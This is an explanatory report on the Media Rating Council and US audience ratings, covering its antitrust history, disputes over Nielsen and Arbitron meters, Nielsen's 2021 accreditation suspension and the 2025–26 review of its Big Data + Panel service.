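Membership is open to organizations that use audience research, including broadcasters, publishers, internet companies, advertising agencies and advertisers. Nielsen and other companies that only measure audiences can't join. This keeps a ratings firm from voting on its own service or a rival's. It also gives the decision to people who know the data well and usually work in research rather than sales. But their employers earn or spend money according to the ratings, so the voters still have an interest in the outcome.

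Sellers of advertising hold more memberships than advertisers do. Large media companies can hold several memberships, each with a vote. The 2009 membership list has separate entries for Fox's broadcast network, its stations, its news channel and its sports business. It includes only a few advertisers, such as Procter & Gamble and Unilever. In *On The Record*, a 2008 MediaPost interview, Ivie said he was seeking more advertisers to give buyers a stronger voice.

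The 2009 figures and the original dues come from Ivie's testimony, the current membership from the Media Rating Council's *Membership* page, and the current number of accredited products from PPC Land.

| | At the start, 1964 | 2009 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 | About 115 | About 170 |
| Annual dues | $7,500 | $12,500, or $6,250 for organizations with revenue under $10 million | Not given on the membership page |
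| Products | | More than 50 submitted for accreditation in the previous year | About 110 accredited in mid-2026 |

The original $7,500 was worth about $52,000 in 2009 dollars, so the real price of membership had fallen by about three-quarters. Recent tax data compiled in AI Analytics' *MEDIA RATING COUNCIL INC* show revenue of $3.17 million. That is about $18,600 for each of 170 members, a rough upper limit on average dues because some revenue may come from other sources.

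Most of the growth in audits has come from digital media. The MRC did about 15 audits a year when Ivie arrived in 2000, and Next TV's *Taking the Measure Of Audience Measurement* later reported 125 under way. Turner's research chief told Next TV that his company wanted accredited data but sometimes had to move a year or two ahead of the MRC. A thorough but slow process can lose influence because customers start trading on new data before the auditors finish.

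### Why the Justice Department had to look at it

The MRC's members compete with one another, and together they buy much of what a ratings firm sells. If they agreed to boycott any service that lacked accreditation, they could ruin its owner or keep a new competitor out of the market. They could also use the threat of a boycott to demand lower prices. American antitrust law restricts such agreements, even when the participants say they are protecting quality.

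The new council therefore submitted its procedures to the Justice Department, which replied in July 1964 that they did not violate the antitrust laws. According to Ivie in the MediaPost interview, the department agreed to take no action against the council or its members as long as they followed the documented procedures.

The Department of Justice showed its concerns in a 1995 review of a plan by independent television stations to pool information on what they paid Nielsen. It noted that the stations would see only combined figures, which would hide what each one paid, and that each would still deal with Nielsen individually. The MRC's rules similarly keep its members' purchasing decisions separate. A firm may sell an unaccredited service, and any member may buy it. The MRC also has a policy of accrediting every applicant that meets its requirements, which makes it harder for members to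 shut out a firm just because they dislike it.

The MRC returned to the Department of Justice in November 2005 with a draft Voluntary Code of Conduct. In April 2008 the department said it would not challenge the proposal. Thomas Barnett, who headed its antitrust division, wrote that audits by associations of customers "do not necessarily raise antitrust issues" and could give the market valuable, unbiased information if they had appropriate safeguards. According to the department's *Digest of Business Reviews*, the new rule was unlikely to discourage competition because it was voluntary, carried no penalty and did not affect firms introducing an entirely new currency. The department reviewed only that rule and did not reassess the whole system.

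The voluntary design that helped the MRC with antitrust law also limits its power. Members can jointly refuse to accredit a service, but each must decide for itself whether to stop using it. Accreditation still matters commercially because buyers and sellers often write it into their contracts, according to PPC Land. Congress did not pass a bill, discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2005, that would have required Nielsen to undergo MRC audits and accept changes if it fell below minimum standards.

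### What the Code added

The Code grew out of a dispute over Nielsen's local people meters, which the firm had begun using in some cities before the MRC finished reviewing them. Government officials asked how the MRC and the ratings firms were supposed to deal with each other, and Ivie found some of the answers needed to be written down more clearly. Much of the Code records existing practice. The main new rule concerns a firm that replaces its own accredited currency with another, as Arbitron was doing in moving from diaries to the PPM.

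Before launching the replacement, such a firm must disclose how the new method changes the ratings, complete an MRC audit and let an MRC committee review the results. The MRC would prefer the firm to get the replacement accredited before launch, and asks it to give "strong consideration" to keeping the old service until then. But the firm can then launch when it likes, even if the committee's review goes badly.

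Many people missed this distinction. MediaPost's *Justice Backs MRC Code, Requires Accreditation Before Launching New Ratings* described accreditation as a condition of launch, as did MrWeb. Arbitron read the text more accurately. In a statement quoted in RBR's *MRC-DOJ announcement raises questions; Ivie responds*, it promised an audit, a committee review and a period in which customers could examine the new data before trading on it, but it did not promise to wait for approval.

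Houston had met the stricter test before the Code existed, since Arbitron kept publishing diary reports there until the PPM had won accreditation.

The MRC's board adopted the Code in December 2008 and then began asking each ratings firm to commit to it. A firm that signs must make its "best efforts", which the Code defines as commercially reasonable efforts, to have all its currency services accredited. Ordinary audit fees generally don't excuse a firm from this commitment. If a firm breaks the Code willfully or repeatedly, the board can suspend it from the accreditation process or announce publicly that it failed to comply. The board can also refer the worst cases to a federal agency, but it has no power to stop the firm from selling its ratings.

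## What happened when ratings firms changed their methods?

When a ratings firm changes its method, some programs' ratings rise and others fall, even if audiences' habits stay the same. Broadcasters whose ratings fall have a financial reason to attack the new method whether or not it is worse than the old one, though their criticisms may also be right. American broadcasters and ratings firms have fought over such changes at least three times, over Nielsen's national people meter in 1987, its local people meters from 2004, and Arbitron's Portable People Meter (PPM) from 2007.

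### The national people meter, 1987

Nielsen's older national meters recorded what a television was tuned to, and the firm relied on diaries from other homes for the viewers' age and sex. The people meter recorded the tuning and the viewers' details at once.

Researchers already had some reason to doubt the old figures. Around 1970, Statistical Research Inc. (SRI) telephoned homes and asked what people were watching at that moment. Its estimate of sets in use was very close to Nielsen's, but it found more young viewers and fewer older ones than Nielsen did. The three networks paid for many such checks through a joint committee they had formed after the 1963 hearings. SRI's co-founder, Gale Metzger, gave this account in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 1372, the FAIR Ratings Act* (2005). Metzger was well informed but hardly neutral, since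 he had started out at Nielsen and later tried to build a rival to it.

By his account, Nielsen introduced the people meter only after AGB, a British company, tried to enter the American market with a similar device and support from CBS and others. Kathy Crawford, who bought local television advertising at the agency MindShare and disagreed with Metzger about most things, also told the committee that the threat from AGB had helped bring about the change.

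The broadcast networks' ratings fell under the new meter. Cable networks usually gain from people meters, according to MediaPost's *Behind the Local Peoplemeter Commotion*. One likely reason is that people filling in a diary forget the few minutes they spent on a minor channel.

The MRC accredited the new service in the late 1980s. Ceril Shagrin, who had helped develop it at Nielsen, could recall only one important change of method before 2004 that Nielsen made without the MRC first reviewing and accepting it. Nielsen made that change in Boston, after the new service was accredited.

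The industry also asked SRI to examine both companies' meters. AGB withdrew from the United States before the work began, so SRI reviewed only Nielsen's. SRI interviewed households that had left the panel, examined the hardware and checked how Nielsen edited its data. In a seven-volume report, it recommended that Nielsen define its procedures and control their quality, keep researching its methods, and give clients a say in its priorities. Nielsen called the review "an outstanding effort." Metzger said that the promised improvements never came, and that Nielsen, which had protected SRI from legal claims over the first study, refused to do so for any further ones.

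In the 1990s SRI built a ratings laboratory called SMART, funded largely by $45 million from some of the networks. It designed its own meters and tested them in Philadelphia. SMART had 30 sponsors by the end, but it closed in 1999 because nobody would finance a national service.

Metzger concluded that Nielsen improved only when it faced competition. Nielsen announced a new digital meter in 1995, while SMART was developing its own, but did not begin installing it in its people meter homes until July 2005. Crawford blamed the broadcasters, who complained of a monopoly but would not pay for a second service. Both explanations can be true. If a rival pushed Nielsen to improve, every network would benefit, even those that contributed nothing, and Metzger said some of the most successful companies had let others pay.

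The complaint in 1987 was about both accuracy and money. The networks had lost ratings, but they also supported research that might have shown the losses to be real. No government body intervened, and the people meter became the national standard for buying and selling television advertising.

### Nielsen's local people meters, from 2004

In the largest cities, Nielsen used household meters to record tuning and diaries to record who was watching. It collected the diaries only four times a year, in the "sweeps" months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Opposites Costar in a TV Ratings Drama*. The average home could receive more than 100 channels by then, so viewers had a lot to remember. The local people meter recorded individual viewing every day and used larger samples. Crawford said advertisers had been asking for this for about 15 years.

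Nielsen tested the meters in New York in February 2004. The audience for *The Parkers*, a UPN comedy popular with Black viewers, came out 62% lower, MrWeb reported. News Corp., whose Fox stations carried several programs with large Black audiences, began a public campaign against the meters. Nielsen's chief executive, Susan Whiting, replied that Black viewers in the new sample watched about as much television as those in the old one, but on different channels, according to Next TV's *Whiting Backs Meters*. Under political pressure, Nielsen postponed the New York launch from April 8 to June 3.

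### "Don't Count Us Out"

The campaign's public face was a coalition called Don't Count Us Out, which included Black and Hispanic community groups and elected officials. Black Enterprise's *Nielsen's Critics Don't Count* remarked that the activist Al Sharpton and News Corp.'s Rupert Murdoch were on the same side. The coalition argued that Nielsen had a poor record of measuring Black and Latino households and that low ratings would mean fewer programs for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV-Viewing Meters Are Opposed in L.A* (2004).

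News Corp. paid an estimated $2 million to $5 million for the campaign. The Glover Park Group, a lobbying firm, later used it as a case study for potential clients on its website. Daily Research News reported that Nielsen called this an admission that Glover Park had "created, organized and directed" the coalition for News Corp. and had arranged a flood of calls that shut down Nielsen's switchboard. The coalition replied that it had always been open about News Corp.'s financial and logistical support, according to Next TV's *Glover Park*. Lorraine Cortes-Vazquez, who led both the Hispanic Federation and the coalition, denied that Fox had recruited her. Some member groups said they had objected to Nielsen's sampling for years.

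Fox's record suggests that money was a large part of its motive. Its network accepted the people meter for national ratings, and its Boston affiliate supported the local version. According to WNYC Studios' *Measure by Measure*, Fox objected because the more accurate meters showed it losing viewers to cable. WARC reported that even the MRC, where Fox was an influential member, was preparing to reprimand Fox's station group.

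The community groups' complaint could still be correct. *Audience Measurement and Media Policy* (Napoli, 2008) asked whether the local meter really threatened programming diversity or whether companies had largely co-opted that concern for commercial purposes. The MRC's audits provide part of the answer.

### What the auditors found

The MRC's George Ivie gave the Senate committee a history of each city.

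| City | Nielsen's launch | The MRC's decisions up to July 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2001 | Denied accreditation after the first audit, then granted it in fall 2002 |
| New York | June 3, 2004 | Withheld accreditation on May 27 and again in August; granted conditional accreditation on October 29 |
| Los Angeles | July 8, 2004 | Reviewed the audit before launch without voting; conditional accreditation began August 19 |
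| Chicago | August 5, 2004 | Reviewed the audit after launch; conditional accreditation began October 1 |
| San Francisco | September 30, 2004 | Audit began after launch; conditional accreditation in March 2005, full accreditation in May |
| Philadelphia and Washington | June 30, 2005 | Audits under way, no accreditation |

The New York audit found that Nielsen had misclassified the race or origin of some panel members. It also found that there were too many "faults," and that some groups had far more than others. A household faults when its data for the day is unusable, for example because someone unplugged the meter or changed channels without logging in. Nielsen then leaves that household out of the day's ratings.

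Conditional accreditation was new for the MRC. Ivie said that the committee considered the local people meter more accurate than the system it replaced but wanted customers to know that the meter still had serious problems. Each side in the dispute tended to mention only one part of that judgment.

### Did the meters undercount Black and Hispanic viewers?

Patrick Mullen, who ran Tribune's 26 television stations, presented figures for one week in July 2005, more than a year after the New York launch. On an average day, the New York ratings left out nearly a third of the Black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34 in the sample. The Chicago ratings left out almost a third of the sample's 443 African Americans. Leaving out that share of a group raises the standard error for the group by about a fifth.

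Crawford objected that faults do not cause undercounting, because Nielsen weights each group to its share of the population. But as with homes that refuse to join a panel, weighting works only if the missing people watch as much as the rest. Ivie testified that households that faulted often used television more than others. Suppose a third of a group faults and watches four hours a day, while the rest watch three. The group's true average is three hours and 20 minutes, but even after weighting, Nielsen would report three hours, which is 10% too low.

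Metzger thought the cause was household size rather than race. Homes with more people and more sets had more faults. In Mullen's figures, households of five or more generally faulted two to three times as often as people living alone. According to Metzger, 11% of White households had at least five members, compared with 20% of Black and almost 30% of Hispanic households. A meter that worked badly in large households would therefore lose a larger share of minority viewers, even if it worked equally well for all households of the same size.

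Nielsen had reasonable replies. When the coalition called its fault rates "staggering" in late 2004, the firm said its critics had picked one unusual week while the rates were generally declining, according to Next TV's *Activists Fault Nielsen Fault Rates*. Crawford added that the old diary system lost even more data on a comparable basis, and that up to 14% of the diaries people returned were unusable. Yet MRC members had regularly voted to accredit the diary system. She suspected that broadcasters tolerated these failings because diaries gave them higher ratings.

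Ivie defended the difference in treatment. He said that people often fault while using the television, whereas they may fail to complete a diary because they are busy or have trouble writing. That is a good reason to worry about faults, but it doesn't show that diaries were more accurate, and Ivie didn't think they were.

Almost everyone agreed that the device worked. A guest on WNYC Studios' *The Count* said that even the coalition, Fox and Univision accepted this, but disputed how Nielsen was introducing it and how many people of color were in Nielsen's samples. The campaign may have made the samples worse because, as Ivie noted, the publicity in New York could have affected households' willingness to take part.

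Napoli left open whether minority programs lost ratings because the new samples were inadequate or because the diaries had overstated those programs' audiences. The evidence suggests both contributed. The audits confirmed defects in the samples, but those defects seem too small to explain one program's 62% fall in ratings. In the example above, an extreme fault rate lowered a group's measured viewing by only 10%. A small sample in a single test could also have produced part of the fall.

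An independent measurement might have settled whether the new ratings were more accurate, as SRI's telephone surveys had helped to do in earlier disputes, but the networks had stopped paying for such work in 1999. Metzger, who wanted more oversight of Nielsen, could therefore say that no one knew, and Whiting, who opposed more oversight, could disagree completely.

### Who intervened

Black Enterprise reported that a court victory in June 2004 allowed Nielsen to continue installing the meters. The following month, Senator Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican and former broadcaster, held a first hearing, where he and Senator Barbara Boxer told the parties to resolve the matter themselves. Representative Charles Rangel had suggested a task force, which reviewed Nielsen's measurement of minority viewers and recommended changes. Nielsen said it adopted many of them. Whiting said the group was meant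 to offset the need for Congress to act.

Burns also asked the FTC to consider overseeing television ratings, but its chairman declined in a letter of March 30, 2005. Whiting quoted the letter's statement that well-constructed self-regulation can be "more prompt, flexible, and effective than government regulation." Crawford, who like Whiting opposed legislation, cited the letter as evidence that Nielsen had not engaged in exclusionary practices, collusion or anticompetitive mergers. American antitrust law does not forbid a company from being the only supplier, so customers could have no alternative to Nielsen even if it had broken no law.

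In May 2005, Tribune and 17 other broadcasting companies asked Nielsen to delay its launches in Philadelphia and Washington. Nielsen refused and also turned down the MRC's offer to mediate. On June 28, the MRC's board recommended that Nielsen complete an audit before entering any more cities. Two days later, Nielsen launched in both cities. According to Mullen, it promised the next day to have audits done before all future launches.

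### The FAIR Ratings Act

Burns responded to the dispute with S. 1372, the FAIR Ratings Act, which would have required a television ratings service to obtain MRC accreditation before selling its ratings. The MRC would have remained a private body, and no government agency would have taken part. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation heard six witnesses on the bill on July 27, 2005.

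Mullen and Metzger supported mandatory accreditation. Broadcasters could not take their business elsewhere, and Nielsen had repeatedly started selling ratings before the auditors finished. Burns doubted that voluntary cooperation would last "once Congress is not paying attention." He also rejected the argument that accreditation would keep out competitors. An audit might cost $100,000, he reasoned, while a new service might cost $100 million to develop. Metzger believed an MRC review would have helped SMART compete. He had only three or four salespeople to Nielsen's 200, and a review would have let him prove the quality of his product to the whole industry at once.

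Whiting said that the main barrier was time. Ivie agreed that accreditation could take a long time, although the audit might last only about a month. Most of the delay came from correcting the problems the auditors found. One firm other than Nielsen had been trying to get full accreditation for almost a decade.

Burns asked whether a new company could get approval by running a pilot before investing fully. Shagrin, who by then chaired the MRC's television committee, said the MRC could approve the meter and the method in advance but not the sample, which it had to see in operation. Under the bill, a company would therefore have to recruit and run a full panel with no revenue from it and no certainty of approval. Nielsen could probably have afforded that, but a new competitor might not have. In New York, the bill would have kept the meters off the market for nearly five months if conditional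 accreditation had counted, and for more than a year if it had not.

Critics also objected to giving Nielsen's customers a veto, and Senators Daniel Inouye and Frank Lautenberg expressed unease about it. Crawford accepted some bias in a voluntary council but thought that if the council's votes were to have legal force, anyone with a stake in the result should be excluded.

The Independent Task Force on Television Measurement's *Select Committee Report* (2005) later supported this concern. Five media groups held 21 of the MRC's 92 votes in 2004, while advertising agencies held eight. An unnamed network researcher told the task force that people now voted for "what is going to serve their companies best" rather than for what they believed was right. The task force had opposed the bill, so it was not neutral. Ivie noted that broadcasters' share of the seats had fallen from 11 of 15 in 1964 to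 27 of 95.

Minority organizations were divided too. BET and TV One, two cable channels aimed at Black viewers, opposed the bill, as did the Urban League. Univision, the largest Spanish-language broadcaster, was neutral. Cable channels stood to gain from people meters, so opposing the bill was also in BET and TV One's commercial interest.

Ivie did not ask for the power the bill would have given the MRC. He worried about antitrust and legal liability, and he did not want a general ban on unaccredited ratings. He preferred the Voluntary Code of Conduct, which the MRC was already drafting. Metzger told Burns that the bill had sped up work on the code.

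Congress never passed the bill, but the threat of legislation led Nielsen to commit publicly to audits before its next launches, in Dallas, Detroit and Atlanta. Years of complaints had failed to win such concessions, as they had before the threat of legislation in 1963.

### Arbitron's Portable People Meter, 2007–2010

At the 2005 hearing, Mullen called Arbitron's PPM a promising new technology and feared that Nielsen would keep it from competing in television measurement. Within a few years, radio stations were making much the same complaints about the PPM that he had made about Nielsen's meters.

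Unlike a diary, the PPM records any encoded station within range, including one playing in a shop. Napoli noted that some stations with minority audiences had significantly lower ratings under the new system, but he left the cause open, as he had for television.

A portable meter works only if people carry it all day. The MRC's reviewers paid close attention to the young adults in the PPM's panels, although the PPM might have seemed likely to measure young people better than diaries did. Napoli observed that young people tend to keep diaries less carefully than older people but are more comfortable with devices.

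Arbitron had waited for the MRC's approval in Houston, but not elsewhere. In October 2008 it began selling PPM ratings as currency in eight markets, including New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and San Francisco, Daily Research News reported. It also gave currency status to the previous two months' figures, which it had released as "pre-currency" data. The MRC accredited one of the eight markets, Riverside–San Bernardino in California, in January 2009. The same device had therefore passed review in some markets but not in others, which suggests that the MRC objected mainly to the panels.

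State officials intervened first. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, opposed the launch. Arbitron went to federal court to stop him from blocking it, and sought the same protection in New Jersey on October 13. Arbitron settled with both states in January 2009, promising to improve its samples and to pursue accreditation. The FCC opened an inquiry that May, and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a hearing in December. Ivie told the committee that self-regulation was still better than government regulation and that the MRC's expertise would be very hard to replace. The PPM remained the standard for buying and selling radio advertising in these cities.

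Here too the complaint was about both bias and revenue, and Arbitron also had revenue at stake. It told the court that a ban would cause its business "severe irreparable harm" and injure its shareholders, according to Daily Research News. A ratings firm that has spent heavily on a new system loses money each month it waits to use it, so it is not a neutral judge of when the system is ready.

### Are ratings protected speech?

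Arbitron's main legal argument was that the First Amendment protected its right to publish estimates. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. A rating is a published statement about the world, and people can disagree about the best way to estimate an audience. If ratings have the same protection as a newspaper's opinion poll, a state would find it very difficult to ban them for using a poor sample.

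The argument for regulation is that a rating is also a commercial product, and the Constitution does not protect a company's false claims about what it sells. The FTC's consent orders of 1962 rested on that principle and let the firms keep publishing. A rule against misdescribing a sample is therefore probably easier to defend than one that forbids publication until a private council approves. The FAIR Ratings Act would have required such approval, although the witnesses in 2005 argued mostly about competition and delay.

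The settlements did not resolve the First Amendment status of ratings. Napoli (2014), in *The Local Peoplemeter, the Portable Peoplemeter, and the Unsettled Law and Policy*, described this as an important legal dispute that had arisen from the two meter launches.

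## What happened when Nielsen lost its accreditation?

The fights over people meters were about new methods, but Nielsen's most serious failure came in 2020, when it stopped maintaining a national panel of a kind it had run for more than thirty years.

### How the panel broke down

Nielsen's staff normally visit homes to repair panelists' meters and sign up new households. The company stopped these visits in March 2020 to protect staff and panelists from COVID-19 and resumed them in late March 2021. Between February 2020 and February 2021, the number of homes supplying usable data on an average day fell from about 36,950 to 29,450, according to *Nielsen in COVID* (2021), a presentation by the Video Advertising Bureau (VAB). The VAB is a trade association of networks and cable companies, which lose money when ratings are too low, but it took these counts from Nielsen's own system. The panel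 lost 28% of its Black homes and 23% of its Hispanic homes, compared with 18% of its White homes.

Many of the homes that stayed in the panel had equipment problems, and Nielsen eventually counted 9,400 that needed attention. Tully (2022) reported in *A maverick CEO is fighting to keep TV's Nielsen ratings on top* that some sent faulty signals and others sent none. Before the pandemic, Nielsen would have dropped all of these homes, according to the VAB, but in June 2020 it changed its procedures without telling clients.

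If a home with a dead meter stays in the sample, it looks like a family that never watches television. Suppose 20% of homes are watching a program and five meters in a sample of 100 have failed. On average, only 19 homes will register as watching, so the program's rating will be 19 instead of 20, an undercount of 5%.

In the summer of 2020, network executives began complaining that Nielsen's figures showed families using television less, even though they were staying home. By Nielsen's count, the share of people who used a television in a given week fell from an average of 92% in 2019 to 87% in early 2021. The share of panel members who watched nothing at all more than doubled, from 2.5% to 5.6%. Nielsen also reported a slight fall in streaming among people aged 18 to 34, while other sources showed a rise.

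Nielsen insisted that its figures were sound. In April 2021 it published a white paper attributing the decline to changing habits, such as a shift to phones, computers and podcasts. It also rejected the VAB's call for independent audits and offered the MRC's usual process instead. By then its technicians were back in panel homes. By April 22 they had dealt with half of the 9,400, repairing most of those and removing the rest at least temporarily. Measured television use had also risen to its highest level since June 2020. Viewing can change for other reasons, but this timing was hard to reconcile with Nielsen's explanation.

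### How large was the undercount?

At the MRC's request, Nielsen recalculated its ratings for February 2021 without the homes that its normal rules would probably have excluded. TV Technology reported that the MRC concluded from the results that Nielsen had understated total television use, including streaming, by 2–6% among adults aged 18 to 49, and conventional viewing by 1–5%.

Nielsen's summary made the error sound smaller. In a statement published in TheWrap's *Nielsen Undercounted Viewers During Pandemic, Audit Finds*, the company said that 93% of the major networks' ratings for commercials in this age group had changed by no more than 0.02 points. Both descriptions can be accurate, because if a program's true rating is 0.4, an error of 0.02 points is 5% of its audience.

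The results only partly supported the networks. Next TV's *Networks, Distributors Blast Nielsen For COVID Response* reported that total television use among people aged 18 to 34 had fallen from 15.1% to 11.2% in a year, a drop of about a quarter. The undercount of at most 6% was for a different age group, but it probably explains only a minor part of that drop. The recalculation was also limited because it removed suspect homes but could not restore the ones that had left the panel.

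Nielsen did a similar analysis for 56 local markets. According to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Statement on Nielsen Local Television Viewing Estimates Analysis* (2021), the errors were generally largest in smaller markets. In cities with local people meters, Nielsen had understated viewing by people aged 25 to 54 by 1% on average. In markets where it combined simpler meters with data from cable boxes, the average understatement was 3.9% and the largest was 9%. In a few markets, the original ratings had been too high.

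### What did it cost the networks?

The VAB estimated that the networks lost $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion in advertising revenue over twelve months. It multiplied the $3.9 billion that advertisers spent on national television in February 2021 by various rates of undercounting, and then by twelve. The published range corresponds to an undercount of about 3.5% to 5%.

This method probably overstates the loss. The MRC had studied February 2021 because it thought the problem was at its worst then. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Statement on VAB’s “Behind Billions of Lost TV Impressions” Report* (2022) objected that the VAB had presented the estimates for that one month as "adjustment factors." If the undercount had grown steadily from zero to its peak over the year, the loss would have been about half the VAB's estimate. Advertisers also gained what the networks lost, because they reached some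 viewers without paying for them.

Nielsen neither confirmed nor contested the estimate. Its chief executive, David Kenny, told Tully that he should have communicated better with clients, but he thought the networks were mainly trying to hide how fast they were losing viewers to streaming. In December 2021 Nielsen disclosed that since September 2020 it had also been undercounting people who watched in places such as bars and restaurants. The VAB said this error had cost another $700 million.

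### The suspension

On August 11, 2021, Nielsen asked for a hiatus, or voluntary pause, in its national television service's accreditation. The Media Rating Council (MRC) disputed Nielsen's explanation. In the *MRC Statement on Accreditation Status of Nielsen’s National Television Service* (2021), George Ivie said the service had "deep-rooted, ongoing performance issues," many of which began before the pandemic.

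On September 1 the MRC announced that its board had voted to suspend accreditation of Nielsen's national and local television services from the middle of the month. Accreditation of the local services had been on hiatus since January, according to Digital TV News' *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services* (2021).

In *MRC Update*, a letter to clients, Kenny (2021) listed what the MRC wanted Nielsen to fix. Nielsen had to return its panel to the target size, have a tested plan for emergencies, and be clearer about changes to its methods. Kenny accepted these points and conceded that Nielsen could have been faster and more transparent.

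The local services were suspended mainly because of Nielsen's plan to add homes that received television only over the internet to its local panels that October. These homes made up nearly 30% of television households in some markets, so leaving them out biased the ratings. But Nielsen had no explicit estimate of how many there were in each market, which it needed to weight them correctly. Adding them too hastily could have biased the ratings in a different way.

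### What did the suspension change?

Nielsen kept selling its ratings during the suspension. Kenny told clients that the market could continue to trade on them "with confidence," and a spokesperson told S&P Global that the decision would not affect "the usability of our data." The networks had been furious, and on an earnings call in August 2021 Discovery's chief executive, David Zaslav, said he had little hope for Nielsen. But by February 2022 no major television customer had withdrawn significant business, according to Tully, and Nielsen's ratings still set the price of 95% of broadcast and cable advertising time.

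In November 2022, the MRC refused to restore Nielsen's accreditation. Next TV reported in *Suspension Of Nielsen Accreditation Stays In Place As Nielsen One Launch Nears* that Nielsen was still the predominant currency for TV advertising.

The suspension helped get the panel repaired. By October 2021 the panel was back above 40,000 homes, and Nielsen had agreed to share changes in its methods with a new MRC subcommittee. Pressure from the networks also helped, having led Nielsen to resume home visits months earlier. But the suspension meant that Nielsen had to satisfy outside auditors before it could say the problem was over. Ivie said at a seminar covered by AdExchanger that the MRC seldom goes this far because removing accreditation "devalues currency" and can destabilize trading.

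Nielsen's rivals gained more attention than revenue. Networks and agencies promised to start buying and selling advertising on other companies' ratings, and several broadcasters made plans to do so. But many programmers were still selling most of their advertising on Nielsen's panel ratings when the MRC restored its national accreditation in April 2023, according to AdExchanger's *Nielsen Wins Back Its Accreditation For National TV Ratings*. CIMM's 2026 estimate that Nielsen receives 85–90% of spending on national currency ratings suggests that its rivals have gained little since.

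The restoration covered only the national panel. AdExchanger's *Comscore Touts MRC Accreditation That Could Outshine Nielsen’s* reported that Nielsen's rival Comscore later won accreditation for both national and local ratings, while Nielsen's local service had still not passed its audits. The local service's accreditation status since then is harder to establish, but Nielsen still sells local ratings and in September 2026 announced four changes to the methods behind them.

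### Trouble with an accredited service

Nielsen was already developing a replacement for panel-only ratings when it regained its national accreditation. The replacement, Big Data + Panel, combines 42,000 panel homes with data from cable boxes, satellite receivers and smart TVs in about 45 million households, according to PPC Land (2026). These devices record what is on but not who is watching, so Nielsen uses machine learning to predict who lives in each home. The MRC accredited the service in January 2025. It became the standard currency that September, and Nielsen ended its panel-only ratings in the last quarter of the year.

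Soon after accreditation, the ratings began to look odd. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026) reports that measured viewing by people aged 25 to 54 was on average more than 10% lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. The MRC also noticed unusual changes in how much the ratings varied and how they compared with panel-only ratings.

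Some of the decline may have been real, but Nielsen's model was biased toward older households, which would also have lowered the figures for this age group. If the model classifies a 40-year-old's home as a retired couple's, viewing there isn't counted in the 25–54 rating but still counts toward the total. If it misclassified one in ten such homes this way and made no errors in the other direction, the group's rating would be about 10% too low.

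In September 2025 the MRC told Nielsen that it had to make four improvements to keep its accreditation.

| What the MRC required | What followed |
|---|---|
| An independent source for estimates of the television technology in American homes | In February 2026 Nielsen adopted a survey by the Advertising Research Foundation, a research body for the advertising industry |
| A more accurate model of who lives in each home | Nielsen planned this for April 2026, then postponed it to August 31 |
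| Simpler weighting, with lower standard errors | Nielsen postponed this to the same date |
| Better representation in the panel, for example of Spanish-speaking homes | The MRC saw notable progress but wanted more work as of March 2026 |

Nielsen delayed the second and third changes because customers wanted more time and data to assess them. The MRC had said in March 2026 it would decide what to do if the schedule slipped. In May it called the delay reasonable and left the accreditation in place (Media Rating Council, *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update*, 2026). It also said it planned no further public updates unless later audits made them necessary.

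The delay pushed the changes past the "upfronts," when networks sell much of the coming year's advertising. Those negotiations were worth about $18 billion in 2025, according to The Current's *Nielsen delays MRC-required fixes to TV currency beyond upfronts*. Customers avoided a sudden change mid-negotiation, but they had to make deals using ratings that Nielsen was about to revise. Nielsen began releasing previews of the changes' combined effect only in June.

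On August 19 Nielsen confirmed that it would make seven changes on August 31, including the two it had delayed. It said the changes would make the ratings more accurate but did not promise that anyone's ratings would rise (Rijo, 2026, *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency*). One change adds more data from wrist-worn meters, which pick up a program's sound and so can detect several people watching together without anyone logging in.

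That change may raise new questions, because Nielsen's accredited national service now partly depends on the PPM. In October 2026 MediaPost reported that the meter had become an integral part of Nielsen's national estimates of people watching together, just as the MRC was revoking or denying the PPM's accreditation in many radio markets. The radio decisions do not show that the meter fails to detect television viewing.

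### What had the MRC certified?

In 2020, Nielsen failed on conformance because it had let its panel fall below target and had changed its procedures without telling clients clearly. The problem with the age model in 2025 was validity, since Nielsen could have applied the model exactly as documented and still ended up with too many older households.

The MRC's standards do cover some aspects of accuracy, so it is fair to ask why the service passed. The model, the weighting and the source of the technology estimates were part of its design, so at least some of their weaknesses were probably present in January 2025. Either the audit missed them or the MRC's members considered them tolerable. The audit reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which. The MRC now publishes its accreditation letters (Media Rating Council, 2026), but a letter like the one it sent to MRI-Simmons, a consumer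 survey, confirms only compliance.

The MRC's continuing supervision worked better than the original approval. The MRC noticed the unusual results within about six months, through its audits, its review of Nielsen's proposed changes and complaints from members. It then got Nielsen to work on specific repairs. But the service kept the same accredited status even while the MRC was warning that it might lose accreditation. Customers would have learned more from conditional accreditation, which the MRC had used for the local people meters.

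Suspending the new service would also have been awkward after Nielsen ended its panel-only ratings, because customers had no older accredited version to go back to.

### Is the MRC still needed?

When the MRC accredited Big Data + Panel in January 2025, the media commentator Evan Shapiro proposed that the industry "fold the MRC." He argued that the council had outlived its usefulness in the digital era and that the only accreditation that mattered was the trust a company earned from customers.

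The pandemic gives this argument some support. The networks noticed the falling figures before the MRC announced any finding, and they continued to use Nielsen after it lost accreditation. But they could not establish the size of the error on their own. Nielsen denied the problem for months and refused the VAB's separate audits. The 2–6% figure came from an analysis Nielsen designed with the MRC. Customers who can't inspect a ratings firm's methods have little basis for deciding how far to trust it.

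A columnist who had worked for two ratings services argued in Barrett Media's *What Should the Future of the Media Rating Council Actually Look Like?* that ratings firms won't show their intellectual property to every customer, but auditors can examine it in confidence. The columnist added that council members can question Nielsen in private for less than an equally skilled consultant would cost. This is a good argument for confidential audits, but such audits don't require Nielsen's customers to vote on the results.

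Other critics want accreditation but doubt that the MRC should provide it. Scott McKinley, who runs the data validation company Truthset, complained that the cost of audits favors incumbents, according to AdExchanger's *The TV Industry Wants Accreditation. But Does It Want The MRC?*. An audit of a complex new currency could cost nearly $1 million. Ivie replied that the MRC tries to help small firms with the expense. McKinley has an interest too, since his company sells a form of verification.

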